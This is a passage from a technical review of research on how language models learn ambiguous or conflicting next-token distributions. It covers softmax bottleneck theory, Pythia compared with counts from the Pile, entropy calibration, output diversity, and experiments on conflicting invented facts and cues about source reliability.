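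The parallelogram is a problem because its four corners lie in one plane, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners. A context's embedding picks out a direction, and the token vectors that extend furthest in that direction get the highest scores. No direction in the plane makes two opposite corners the furthest and leaves the other two behind. More dimensions remove the difficulty. Zucchet and colleagues prove that, for a large vocabulary, the layer can represent every even split among *k* tokens if and only if

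*h* ≥ 2*k*.

An embedding with 2*k* dimensions is enough to split the probability almost evenly among *k* tokens. If each token has its own number *t*, the embedding can be chosen so that a token's score is, apart from a constant, −(*t* − *t*₁)²(*t* − *t*₂)²…(*t* − *t*ₖ)², where *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the numbers of those *k* tokens. The *k* tokens then tie for the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by a large enough factor brings the distribution as close as one likes to an even split. The expression is a polynomial of degree 2*k*, and the embedding's entries are its 2*k* coefficients other than the constant term, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

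For *k* = 1, two dimensions are enough. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) likewise shows that, with two or more dimensions, the limit on rank does not stop a model from ranking the right token first and getting its probability right. In theory, the limit therefore does not affect greedy decoding. Godey and Artzi think the last layer does more harm during training, by restricting the gradients that reach the rest of the network.

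Ten equal continuations need 20 dimensions and a hundred need 200. Large models have far more. OLMo-2 13B, an openly released model with 13 billion parameters, has embeddings with 5,120 entries, enough by this formula for 2,560 equal continuations. The theorem also requires the layer to handle every set of *k* tokens, including sets that no sensible text would bring together. However, the polynomial construction works only if the embeddings are extremely precise. Zucchet and colleagues prove that when the embeddings have small errors, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* ln(*d*/*k*) is enough, though they don't specify the constant. The errors that the layer can tolerate shrink as 1/√*k*.

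This kind of restriction may do little harm in practice. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) cites a speech recogniser whose developers cut its parameters by 30–50% by lowering the rank of the last layer, without increasing word errors. But word errors mostly depend on which word the model ranks first, while the restriction mainly affects how the model divides probability among several words.

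### Slower fitting

Suppose now that the layer has enough storage and enough dimensions. Training still takes longer when more continuations compete. For a single context, Zucchet and colleagues follow the gradient of the expected loss and measure time *t* as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. At first the layer gives all *d* tokens the same probability, and its KL divergence from the truth is ln(*d*/*k*). The push on each score is the true probability minus the predicted one, which for the right tokens is about 1/*k*. Early in training the KL divergence is therefore about

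ln(*d*/*k*) − *t*/*k*,

and late in training it is about

*k*(*d* − *k*)/(*td*), or roughly *k*/*t*.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a context with a hundred continuations starts with a smaller error than a context with one (6.2 nats against 10.8), because an even guess over the whole vocabulary is closer to the true distribution. By *t* = 5, the error has fallen by 5 nats for the context with one continuation and by only 0.05 for the other, so the context with one continuation now has the smaller error. Late in training, the context with a hundred continuations takes about a hundred times as long to reach the same small error.

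Part of this difficulty would affect any learner, because estimating a distribution takes more samples when more outcomes are possible. Seeing each of ten equally likely continuations at least once takes 29 observations on average, and seeing each of a hundred takes 519. For the best estimates based on counting, the KL divergence from the true distribution is proportional to the number of possible continuations divided by the number of observations. Even a perfect learner would therefore show a curse of ambiguity in contexts that are rare in the corpus.

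### Noise from seeing one token at a time

The calculation above used the true probabilities as targets, but ordinary training uses the single token that came next. Each new token pushes the scores away from their best values, and the loss pulls them back, more strongly the further they have moved. With a constant learning rate *η*, the two effects eventually balance. In the toy model, the variance among the scores of the *k* right tokens settles at *η*(*k* − 1)/(2*k*), and the resulting extra KL divergence is

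*η*(*k* − 1)/(4*k*).

In their main text, Zucchet and colleagues set *η* = 1 and give this floor as (*k* − 1)/(4*k*), which approaches a quarter of a nat as *k* grows. That number is easy to misread, because the floor is proportional to the learning rate and the derivation assumes a small one. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which in this model would shrink the floor towards zero.

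| Quantity, for *d* = 50,000 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts the layer can store, relative to *k* = 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| Smallest sufficient embedding dimension | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| KL divergence before training | 10.8 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Reduction by *t* = 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Late error at *t* = 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Noise floor, *η* = 1 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.248 |
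| Noise floor, *η* = 0.01 | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |

Unlike the other quantities, the noise floor increases almost entirely between one continuation and ten, so it separates contexts with only one continuation from ambiguous ones but hardly distinguishes between degrees of ambiguity.

For a two-way conflict like Ostley's founding date, all these problems are small. Two continuations take about twice the storage of one and need four dimensions. For a 70/30 split, the noise calculation gives a floor of about 0.105*η*. At a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of 1847 would typically stray about 7 percentage points from 70%, and at 0.001 less than one point. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a large error when a frequent context has two competing answers. It predicts much more difficulty for contexts like "the cat sat on the", where dozens of words could follow.

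### A transformer trained on known probabilities

To test the theory on a complete network, Zucchet and colleagues needed a language whose true probabilities they knew. They took TinyStories, a corpus of simple short stories, kept its 2,000 most frequent words, and counted how often each word followed each pair of words. Then they generated new text by repeatedly drawing the next word according to these counts. The new text therefore comes from a trigram model, whose true next-word distribution is known for each of about 1.1 million pairs.

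They trained a transformer with 4 layers and 4 million parameters on about 100 million words of this text. Among pairs that occurred equally often, its KL divergence from the true distribution was larger when the effective support size was larger. The transformer mostly erred by spreading probability too widely, including to words that never follow the pair. If the same happened with Ostley, the model would give the two years slightly less than 70% and 30%, and the remainder would go to years that no sentence mentions.

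In ordinary text, it is partly useful to give some probability to words that never followed a context in the corpus, because they may well follow it in the next document. Here it is purely an error, because the researchers defined the correct distribution by the corpus counts.

The researchers did four more sets of runs, each changing one thing about the model or its training. To compare the sets, they fitted the logarithm of the error as a linear function of ambiguity and frequency, and tracked where the fitted error was 0.5 nats.

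- A wider network and longer training reduced the error by a similar factor at all levels of ambiguity.
- A longer embedding helped mainly with ambiguous pairs and made almost no difference to pairs with a single continuation. The useful range ended at 256 entries, because the rest of the network was only that wide.
- Using the full true distribution as the target at each step, in place of one sampled word, also helped mainly with ambiguous pairs.

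The results for embedding length and the training target are the better evidence for the theory, because they show the selective effect it predicts. A uniform gain from more parameters or steps fits the formulas for storage and late fitting, but it would also fit many other explanations. None of the runs showed the early phase, when networks should learn ambiguous contexts especially slowly, presumably because even the shortest run was already past it.

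Changing the target removes the noise in the updates, but it also gives the network more information, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. After a single occurrence of a pair, the network has seen the probability of every word that can follow, including words that a sample of that size would probably have missed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information, which would reduce the number of observations any learner needs.

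### Two sizes of OLMo-2

The true distributions for natural text are unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues treated the predictions of a base model, OLMo-2 13B, as the truth. They scored a smaller base model from the same family, OLMo-2 1B, against these predictions at about 51 million positions in text from the models' training corpus. Because long contexts rarely recur, they estimated how many other contexts had similar embeddings in the larger model and used this in place of a context's frequency.

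Among contexts with similar estimated frequency, the 1B and 13B models disagreed more where the 13B model's distribution was more spread out. On logarithmic scales, effective support size accounted for up to 37% of the variation in KL divergence within a frequency band, while the number of tokens above a minimal probability accounted for up to 68%. A 7B model came closer to the 13B model than the 1B model did, and it improved most on common contexts with few continuations.

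This is rather weak evidence about errors, because the test measures disagreement between two models, and Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that the 13B model is far from the true distribution of text. If both models leak probability in the same way, the test misses the leak and understates the problem. The test could also overstate the problem, because both the ambiguity score and the KL divergence depend on the 13B model's predictions. Wherever that model mistakenly spreads its probability too widely, both numbers go up, even if the 1B model is closer to the truth.

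The frequency estimate also has a weakness. In the artificial language, where the researchers could check it, its correlation with the true frequency was 0.86 when they counted every position in the text, but only 0.30 when they counted each distinct context once, which gave rare contexts as much weight as common ones.

### Numbers written in words

Results from a second artificial language seem at first to contradict the curse of ambiguity. *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, 2026) used the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words. The researchers assigned each number a probability, trained a model on samples amounting to 10% of the numbers, and compared the model's probabilities with the assigned ones. The model was built like GPT-2 but had only 6.3 million parameters. In one version, all the numbers were equally likely,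 and the model's probabilities were very close to uniform.

| True distribution over the numbers | Reported KL, first checkpoint | Reported KL, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Probability rises steadily with size | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Binomial, concentrated near one million | 82.1 | 24.9 |

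These figures are more reliable as a rough ranking than as exact divergences. Ranga and colleagues estimated KL divergence as half the average squared difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is accurate only when the probabilities are close. Their figure for the binomial distribution is very high, although the model's curve follows the true one closely in their plot. On the wave of period 3, a model that gave every number the same probability would have a true KL divergence of about 0.30, well below the 0.73 they report.

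The model writes one word at a time from a vocabulary of 37 tokens, so it chooses among at most a few dozen words at each step, which is far less ambiguous than choosing among two million equally likely outcomes at once. The same choices also recur constantly, since the words that can follow "three hundred and" can also follow "four hundred and", so the network can learn one distribution from a huge number of examples. Zucchet and colleagues compare contexts that occur equally often and share little with one another, but their theory predicts small errors where few words are possible and the pattern is very common, so the two studies are compatible.

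Ranga and colleagues' model failed when the wave had a period of 3, where the probability depends on the remainder after division by 3. The network would have to work out the remainder from all the words together, whereas with a period of 10 the probability depends on the last digit, which is visible in the last word or two. The network apparently didn't work out the remainder, and gave about the same probability for numbers with different remainders. Cross-entropy leads to this result when a network can't tell contexts apart, and the number of continuations was not the problem here. A larger network or longer training might have found the rule, but the experiments covered only one size of model.

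About 0.5% of the strings the model wrote were not correctly formed numbers, and training on more of the language barely reduced this. The model also gave short numbers such as "one" far too much probability when all numbers should have been equally likely. About 1.1 million of the two million numbers begin with the word "one", and only one of them ends there, so the model should stop after an initial "one" about one time in a million. Stopping is normal after "one" at the end of a longer number, and the network seems to carry some of that tendency over to the start. This barely affects the overall KL divergence, so a model can match a distribution well on average and still give a rare string many times its true probability.

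### What artificial languages leave out

Natural text contains regularities that let a network predict the next word in contexts it has rarely or never seen. In the comparison of the OLMo-2 models, Zucchet and colleagues found a group of apparently rare contexts where the 1B and 13B models agreed almost perfectly. In many of them, the text repeated something from earlier in the passage, such as a biblical name or a line in a table of statistics. Finding where the preceding word had appeared earlier in the passage and copying the word that followed it would have given the right answer in 61% of these cases, compared with 11% elsewhere. A theory in which each context has to be stored separately does not account for this.

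Such regularities might help most with ambiguous contexts, which are the hardest to store. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a network has more time to find a shared rule for these contexts because it memorises them more slowly than sequences with a single continuation.

The artificial languages also lack much of what makes conflicting continuations interesting. In the 3-gram language, the next word depends only on the last two, whereas in real text an earlier sentence about the county might show which Ostley the writer means. In both languages, every continuation is legitimate by definition, because the researchers' chosen probabilities are the only standard of correctness. The languages therefore contain no factual errors, such as a wrong year in a guidebook, and no clues that would help a network recognise them.

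## Trained models compared with counts in their own training text

Natural text contains wrong years, and sometimes clues that they are wrong. For a few models, the developers have published the training corpus, so anyone can count what followed a string and compare the frequencies with the model's probabilities. Izzo did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, academic papers, computer code and other text.

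### Counting what followed 84,000 strings

Searching the whole Pile separately for every string would take too long, so Izzo used a suffix array, which is a list of all the positions in a corpus, sorted by the text that starts at each one. All occurrences of "Settlers founded Ostley in" are next to each other in the list, and a program can find the first and last of them quickly, as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The count is the number of entries from the first to the last. Repeating the search with each possible next token added gives the conditional frequencies.

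Because long strings rarely recur, Izzo drew a stratified sample of 83,963 strings. It covers nine lengths, from 1 to 64 tokens, and seven frequency bands, from fewer than ten occurrences to more than a million. Izzo aimed for similar numbers in each combination of length and frequency, and took every available string where there were too few. Only 14 of the sampled 64-token strings occur more than a million times. The model received each string as its whole context, and Izzo computed the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the frequencies of continuations in the training data. Frequent strings make up a much larger share of the sample than of ordinary text, so percentages of the sample do not apply to the text a model usually receives.

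Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, had made similar comparisons on a smaller scale. According to Izzo, most of these comparisons used a model with 160 million parameters trained on TinyStories, and the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. Nguyen also included strings that never occur in the training text, dropping words from the front until the remaining string did occur. For example, if "Settlers founded Ostley in" never occurs, one can count what follows "founded Ostley in", or just "in". Izzo excluded such strings because the frequencies after a shortened string are not the ones that minimise the training loss.

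### Close agreement, mostly where nothing conflicts

For 20% of the sample, the distance between model and counts was at most 0.0056. On the Ostley corpus, that would be the difference between 70/30 and 70.56/29.44. The rest ranged from moderate distances to almost complete disagreement. Izzo compared the two extremes with the whole sample, and the medians for the 12-billion-parameter model were as follows.

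| Median, Pythia 12B | Closest tenth | Whole sample | Furthest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Occurrences in the corpus | 22,009 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Entropy of the counts (nats) | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Entropy of the model's probabilities (nats) | 0.0007 | 2.51 | 4.52 |

In the tenth of strings where the models match the counts most closely, the counts have almost no entropy, so the same continuation nearly always follows each string. Many of these strings are templates, such as the line that introduces an answer on a question-and-answer site, or markup from scientific papers. The close agreement therefore mainly shows that the models learned fixed phrases, and is weak evidence about conflicting continuations.

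One of Izzo's best-fitting examples does involve conflicting continuations. The string *-type="table-fn*, from the markup for table footnotes, occurs about 5.4 million times. The counts of its continuations have an entropy of 0.52 nats, which would mean a split of about 78/22 if there were only two. The model's entropy is 0.53 nats, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.01. So a large model can match a divided distribution almost exactly when the string is extremely common and has few competing continuations.

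Agreement generally improved with model size and with training. The average entropy of the model's probabilities over the sample fell from 3.14 nats at 410 million parameters to 2.75 at 2.8 billion, then rose slightly to 2.86 at 12 billion. The average entropy of the counts was 1.59. In average distance, the 12-billion-parameter model broke the trend only for single-token strings. The developers incorrectly initialized the two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, so the trend is less reliable at those sizes.

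### Misfits after rare and frequent strings

Most of the large distances in the furthest tenth come from the counts rather than from failures of the model. The string "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the corpus, so whichever token followed it has a frequency of 100%. The model spreads its probability over the equivalent of about 470 tokens, and the distance rounds to 1.00. A perfect model of English would do no better. If 470 continuations were equally likely, it would give the observed one a probability of 0.2%, and its distance from the count would be 0.998.

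Some rare strings have small or moderate distances, although the model has probably not memorised them either. Izzo mentions numbered lists and error reports from computer programs, where similar strings elsewhere make the next token predictable.

LeBrun and co-authors (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided unreliable counts by training models on artificial languages with known probabilities. The models gave too little probability to sequences from these languages, and they underestimated rarer sequences more. Models can therefore underestimate rare text even when measured against exact probabilities. This can't be established from a sequence that appears only once in a corpus, because a single occurrence is too little data to estimate its true probability.

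After frequent strings, sampling error is much smaller, so a large distance usually means a real misfit. Among strings with at least 10,000 occurrences, Izzo found a rank correlation of +0.81 between the entropy of the counts and the distance for the 12-billion-parameter model. For example, the Java fragment *@Expose private String*, which is followed by a variable name, occurs 14,151 times. The effective support size is about 310 in the counts and about 1,000 in the model, and the distance is 0.79. If 310 names were equally likely, sampling error alone would put the counts only about 0.06 from the true probabilities. Rare names would raise that figure, but probably not close to 0.79.

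The curse of ambiguity predicts this pattern. Izzo also found that, among frequent strings with high entropy, longer ones fitted better (the correlation between length and distance was −0.70), and suggests that a longer input may let a transformer express more kinds of distribution.

Another possible reason is the way Pythia was trained. A short string is the model's whole context only when it starts a block of training text, which happens about seven times in one pass through the corpus for a string with 14,151 occurrences. At all other occurrences, the model also has the preceding code, which often narrows down the variable's name. The count averages over all those programs, but the model is hardly ever trained to predict that average. For a 64-token string, the preceding text usually adds less, so the count is closer to what the model learned to predict. This can't be the whole explanation,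 because Zucchet and colleagues found the same effect of ambiguity in an artificial language where only the last two words mattered. But it means a distance of 0.79 on a bare fragment of code may overstate the error in normal use.

### Tests of position, output layer and random seed

Izzo tested the models on 56,052 strings that occur at block starts. The models were closer to counts from the whole corpus than to counts from block starts alone, even though the training loss strictly depends on strings at those positions. Whole-corpus counts have an advantage because they rest on far more occurrences, so Izzo also counted strings only where they begin one token after a block start, and separately only where they begin 1,024 tokens after it. The models' distances from the counts at all three positions were nearly identical, so what the models learned about a string hardly depended on its position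 in a block.

To check the counting software, Izzo trained a model for 500 steps on each of two batches of text. The expected effect appeared with so much repetition, and shifting the strings by one token made the fit clearly worse.

The softmax bottleneck could also prevent a model from matching the counts. To test this, Izzo removed the rest of the network and gave each string its own list of 2,560 adjustable numbers, the length of the embedding in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Fitting these lists and the token vectors directly to the counts produced probabilities much closer to the counts than those of even the largest Pythia model. The last layer could therefore have represented these distributions. The test is easier than real training, though, because a network has to compute its embeddings from the text, and Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training. Half the strings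 also have an entropy of 0.24 nats or less, and distributions concentrated on so few continuations need few dimensions.

Chance in training also accounts for some of the distance. Izzo compared models of the same size whose training differed only in the random starting parameters and the order of the text. At 70 million parameters, two such models were on average further from each other than from the counts. At the two larger sizes in this comparison, the models were closer to each other than to the counts, so most of the remaining distance was systematic. Some of that systematic distance is desirable, because a good model should not copy continuations that occurred only once.

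The average training loss hides most of these differences. Izzo found that, at a few points during training, a model briefly put its probability on a single meaningless token after short strings, which is easy to miss in the average. *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a small model trained on 120 invented facts. Between the fifth and twelfth passes, the model's mean loss on new questions rose by 60%, while the median stayed near zero and the share of wrong answers rose by only about three percentage points.

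### Entropy that rises as a model writes

Izzo's comparison covers only the next token. When a model writes a longer text, it continues from its own output, so small errors can build up. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this by comparing a model's loss on human text with the entropy of its probabilities as it writes. If the model had the true probabilities, the KL divergence would be zero, so the two would be equal. Cao and colleagues call a model entropy-calibrated when the two are equal.

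A model can pass this test with wrong probabilities. On the Ostley corpus, a model that assigns 50/50 probabilities passes because its entropy and loss are both 0.693 nats. A model that assigns 90/10 fails because its entropy, 0.325, is well below its loss, 0.765. A gap between entropy and loss is therefore evidence against frequency matching, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence for it.

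Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models of up to 72 billion parameters, from four families including Pythia. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. They received 128 tokens of the human text and generated up to 1,024 more. Loss on the human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. The entropy of the models' own text was higher than this loss, and the gap widened as they generated more.

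Larger models were hardly better for articles and stories. In the two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times as large had a gap about a quarter smaller. In Pythia and Llama 2, the gap barely changed with size. For code, the exponent in the newer families was about −0.35, so a tenfold increase in size more than halved the gap.

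To explain the difference, Cao and colleagues analyse a simple learner that has seen *m* tokens and loses its way whenever it produces one that it saw only once. The chance of this at each step is the share of its training text made up of tokens seen once, the same kind of quantity that sets the minimum hallucination rate in Kalai and Vempala's proof. If the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, this chance is proportional to

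*m*^(1/α − 1).

For the code, α is 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33. For the stories, α is 1.114 and the exponent is −0.10, so reducing the risk tenfold would take about ten billion times as much text. The closer α is to 1, the greater the number of rare tokens each new piece of text adds.

These exponents are close to the measured ones, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. For the Wikipedia articles, α is 0.918, so the formula predicts that the risk grows with more data. Strictly, the formula doesn't apply when α is 1 or less, because the frequencies of an unlimited vocabulary would then add up to infinity.

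Developers can reduce the entropy by lowering the temperature, a number that divides all the scores before softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. In the experiments, both this and the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot lowered the entropy but raised the loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction could, in principle, lower the entropy without raising the loss. It would make a token less probable if the text after it was likely to have high entropy. But it is not practical, because it would need a separate predictor of future entropy for each position and each token in the vocabulary.

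### Output that varies less than the training text

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) reports that three families of base models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, write less varied text than people do. We would expect the opposite if the models' entropy were too high. Wu and Farnia took three-token openings from paragraphs in the models' training corpora, had each model write the next two tokens, and compared the variety of these continuations with that of the two tokens that followed in the corpus.

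They repeated this with greedy decoding, with sampling from the full distribution, and with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens that together have at least 90% of the probability. The table gives their estimate of the effective number of distinguishable continuations, based on 20,000 openings.

| Model | Training text | Full sampling | Nucleus sampling | Greedy decoding |
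|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 339 | 298 | 285 | 227 |
| Pythia 1B | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 266 | 240 | 230 | 174 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

We would expect greedy decoding to reduce variety, but the shortfall of 8–12% with full sampling is surprising. It was no smaller in the larger models. Wu and Farnia also tested longer texts, and found that GPT-Neo's shortfall was 11% when it wrote 64 tokens after an 8-token opening, and less than 2% when it wrote 16 tokens after a 32-token opening.

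A simpler count of words supports the same conclusion. With full sampling, OLMo mentioned 83 different countries, compared with 95 in the training continuations, and the effective number of countries was 42, compared with 54. Sports and occupations showed smaller differences in the same direction. These word counts are easier to interpret than the main measure, but they pool mentions from all openings, so they do not show which contexts the model gets wrong.

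Research on chatbots has also found narrowing. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) give the example of models that write only positive reviews of books with a mixed reception. Later training may account for some of this narrowing, although Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that such training mainly brings out preferences that base models already have.

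### Whether the results conflict

Pythia models appear in all three comparisons, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement. The results also seem to require opposite corrections. Cao and colleagues had to lower the temperature below 1 to bring the entropy of the models they tested down to their loss, whereas Wu and Farnia had to raise OLMo's temperature to about 1.9 to match the variety of its training text. At that temperature, the output fitted the training text poorly in other respects.

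Length explains only part of this. The rise in entropy builds up over as many as 1,024 tokens, whereas Wu and Farnia's texts have at most 64. But in their data the shortfall in variety grew with length, which we would not expect if the rise in entropy were merely too small to notice in short texts.

The measures differ more fundamentally. Wu and Farnia have only one continuation for each opening in the corpus, so they can't compute an entropy for each opening. They use a separate network to turn each opening and each continuation into a list of numbers, and calculate an entropy from how similar these lists are. They then subtract the entropy of the openings from that of the opening–continuation pairs. Ordinary conditional entropy is the average of the entropies in individual contexts, but they note that their result need not be.

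As an extreme example, suppose a corpus gives 100 towns 100 different founding years, always the same year for the same town. The entropy in each context is zero, but if the measure treats the 100 openings as nearly identical and the years as distinct, it gives a count of about 100 distinguishable continuations. If a model has not learned the individual years and spreads its probability evenly over the same 20 popular years for every town, its entropy in each context is 3.0 nats, which is far too high, but it has only about 20 distinguishable continuations. Both results would be correct, and both would show that the model fails to match the corpus frequencies.

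The choice of reference text could also contribute. For OLMo, Wu and Farnia kept only paragraphs with at least 500 characters and three sentence endings, and they built the reference text for the other models the same way. The models also learned from headings, lists and code, so a model that matched the whole corpus could still differ from these paragraphs. Izzo's counts don't use this kind of filter.

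The sampling may also be a problem. Wu and Farnia set the nucleus threshold to 100% to sample from the full distribution. But they used the Hugging Face versions of the models, and Hugging Face's standard software has long had a separate default that keeps only the 50 most probable tokens. They do not mention turning it off. If it was on, it would have cut the most variety after short openings, where they found the largest shortfalls.

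Izzo's data do not show whether the models' entropy is usually too high or too low. All four frequent strings listed as poor fits have higher entropy in the model than in the counts, but Izzo selected them for their large distances. Average entropy over the whole sample is also higher in the model, but the sample includes many rare strings, whose counts understate the true entropy. A more direct test would compare the ordinary entropy of Pythia's next-token probabilities with that of the unfiltered counts, using three-token openings that occur thousands of times in the Pile. Neither the choice of paragraphs nor the sampling software would then affect the result.

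## Conflicting facts and cues to their source

The frequencies that minimise cross-entropy depend on the whole context, including any sign of where a claim comes from. Suppose a larger corpus has 100 sentences about Ostley's founding after the words "From a guidebook:" and another 100 after "From a county history:". The guidebooks give 1847 in 95 cases and 1852 in five, and the county histories do the reverse. Each year makes up half of the 200 sentences, but cross-entropy is lowest when a model gives 1847 a probability of 95% after the guidebook heading and 5% after the county history heading, rather than 50% after both.

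A model that ignores the headings can do no better than give each of the two years a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.693 nats on the year. A model that uses them can predict a sharper distribution under each heading, which lowers the loss to 0.199 nats. Many cues are less explicit than a heading. If the network has to infer the kind of source from the style, and is right 80% of the time, the best it can do is give 77% to the year that is usual in the inferred source, for a loss of 0.539 nats.

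Using the cue improves the predictions without making them truer. After "From a guidebook:" the best model gives 95% to the wrong year.

Most people who ask about Ostley will use neither heading, and for those questions the corpus has no frequency to match. A reasonable answer would average the two distributions, weighting each by how likely its kind of source is given the question, which is Bayesian updating over sources. If the source is 90% likely to be a guidebook, the result is 86/14. Experiments on cues therefore need to separate two effects. A cue in the context can change the answer, and using it lowers the training loss. A cue seen only in training can also affect how the model later answers without it, but the training loss does not depend on those later answers.

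### Two biographies and no cue

To see what happens without a cue, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that named a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for instance, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They further trained four models of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters on these texts, then had each model complete sentences such as "Niels Cavalli studied at University of". Nothing marks either biography as the better source, so the loss is lowest when a model gives the two answers equal probability.

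The models gave the answer from the second biography for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people, depending on the model. In GPT-2 XL, the average difference between the probabilities of the two answers was near zero. The entropy of the predictions was clearly higher than in a model trained without the contradictory biographies, so the probability was often divided within individual cases. Without the entropy result, the other two could be explained by a model that put nearly all the probability on the first answer for half the people and on the second for the rest.

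Pham and colleagues also looked for where in the network the conflict appears. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's last layer to the intermediate results of earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy fell in the same way in the models trained with and without conflicts up to about layer 40 of 48. In the last few layers, it continued towards zero in the model trained without conflicts and rose towards 1 in the one trained with them. The other three models showed the same pattern.

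To test which components cause the answer, they used activation patching, which copies the output of one component from one run of a network into another. Replacing the output of the best single attention layer changed the answer from the second biography's to the first's in 24% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 63–73% in the other models. Attention layers consist of many heads, which each move information between positions in the text. Amplifying the 30 heads that contributed most to the first answer switched 84–99% of the answers.

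The same intervention switched only 48–78% of answers on DynamicQA, a collection of real facts that change over time or that people dispute. The researchers trained the models on altered versions of these facts too, but many of the competing answers had already appeared in the models' ordinary training text, in unknown numbers and contexts. The researchers also searched for heads that mattered in at least half of the conflicts. Patching these heads switched at most 52% of answers about invented people and 29% on DynamicQA, so there was little sign of a shared mechanism for settling conflicts. Pham and colleagues think it more likely that separate sets of components retrieve each fact and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

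That would be unsurprising here, since the biographies gave the models no way to learn which version to favour. The search was also fairly coarse and covered only attention heads, although other parts of a transformer help to recall facts. These models could have a mechanism for weighing sources that can't be detected with data that has no sources.

### Style and source reliability

Earlier studies did attach cues to the conflicting versions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, also invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of details. For each person, five biographies in one style contained the first set, and five in another style contained the second. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on both, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two versions of short test sentences. Their preference score is the percentage of sentences for which the model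 gave the higher probability to the version from the style named first in the comparison.

| First style versus second | Birth date | Employer | Average of five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper versus novel | 80.1 | 55.0 | 63.9 |
| Newspaper versus social media | 77.6 | 52.5 | 60.7 |
| Scientific report versus novel | 75.5 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| Good versus poor spelling | 74.5 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
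| Newspaper versus scientific report | 48.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Both versions were equally frequent, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would score near 50. The model preferred formal and correctly spelled text, and in the Pythia family the preference for newspapers grew with model size. The scores don't measure how strong these preferences were.

The result also differs from the two sharp distributions in the Ostley example. When Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspapers' version, by 64.8 to 35.2, whereas a model using style as a cue should have given the novels' version. So style seems to have affected how well the model learned each version more than which version it recalled in a matching context. One reason might be that details are easier to extract from newspaper prose than from a sentence that begins "Once upon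 a time".

Li and colleagues suggest a more interesting reason, that models learn which kinds of text agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this with cues that had no prior meaning, they put the names of invented newspapers before biographies. For one group of people, they added biographies without a newspaper name, which either supported two sets of newspapers equally or favoured one set. A second group had no extra support for either side. When the support for the first group was balanced, the model showed almost no preference between the newspapers' claims about the second group. When it favoured one set of newspapers, the model also favoured their claims about the second group. The same effect appeared even when the only cue was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

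The same method removed the preference for newspapers over novels when the support was balanced, and reversed it when the support favoured novels nine to one. This is good evidence that consistency with other text can create or remove a preference. Li and colleagues did not test whether the original preference arose that way during pretraining.

The order of the text mattered too. When the newspaper's name came at the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer grouped newspapers by reliability. A network that reads from left to right can't use the name to predict claims that come before it.

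In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) had already found a related effect, using random strings as the cues. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on questions and answers about them. Separate statements, each beginning with one of two random tags, linked the aliases to names. The name always fitted the answers when the statement began with one tag, and never when it began with the other. For example, if a statement with the first tag linked an alias to Cleopatra, the answers gave that alias's occupation as "queen".

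In a further stage, the model saw statements about new aliases with both tags, but no questions or answers. It then answered questions about a new alias better if the linking statement had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it first became noticeable at a billion parameters. The training loss was essentially the same for statements with either tag, so the model had learned both kinds equally well, and the tag affected how much it used them when answering questions.

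Trust is too simple a description of this effect. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which they could not explain. The effect also disappeared when the name came before the alias.

### Truth as something to infer

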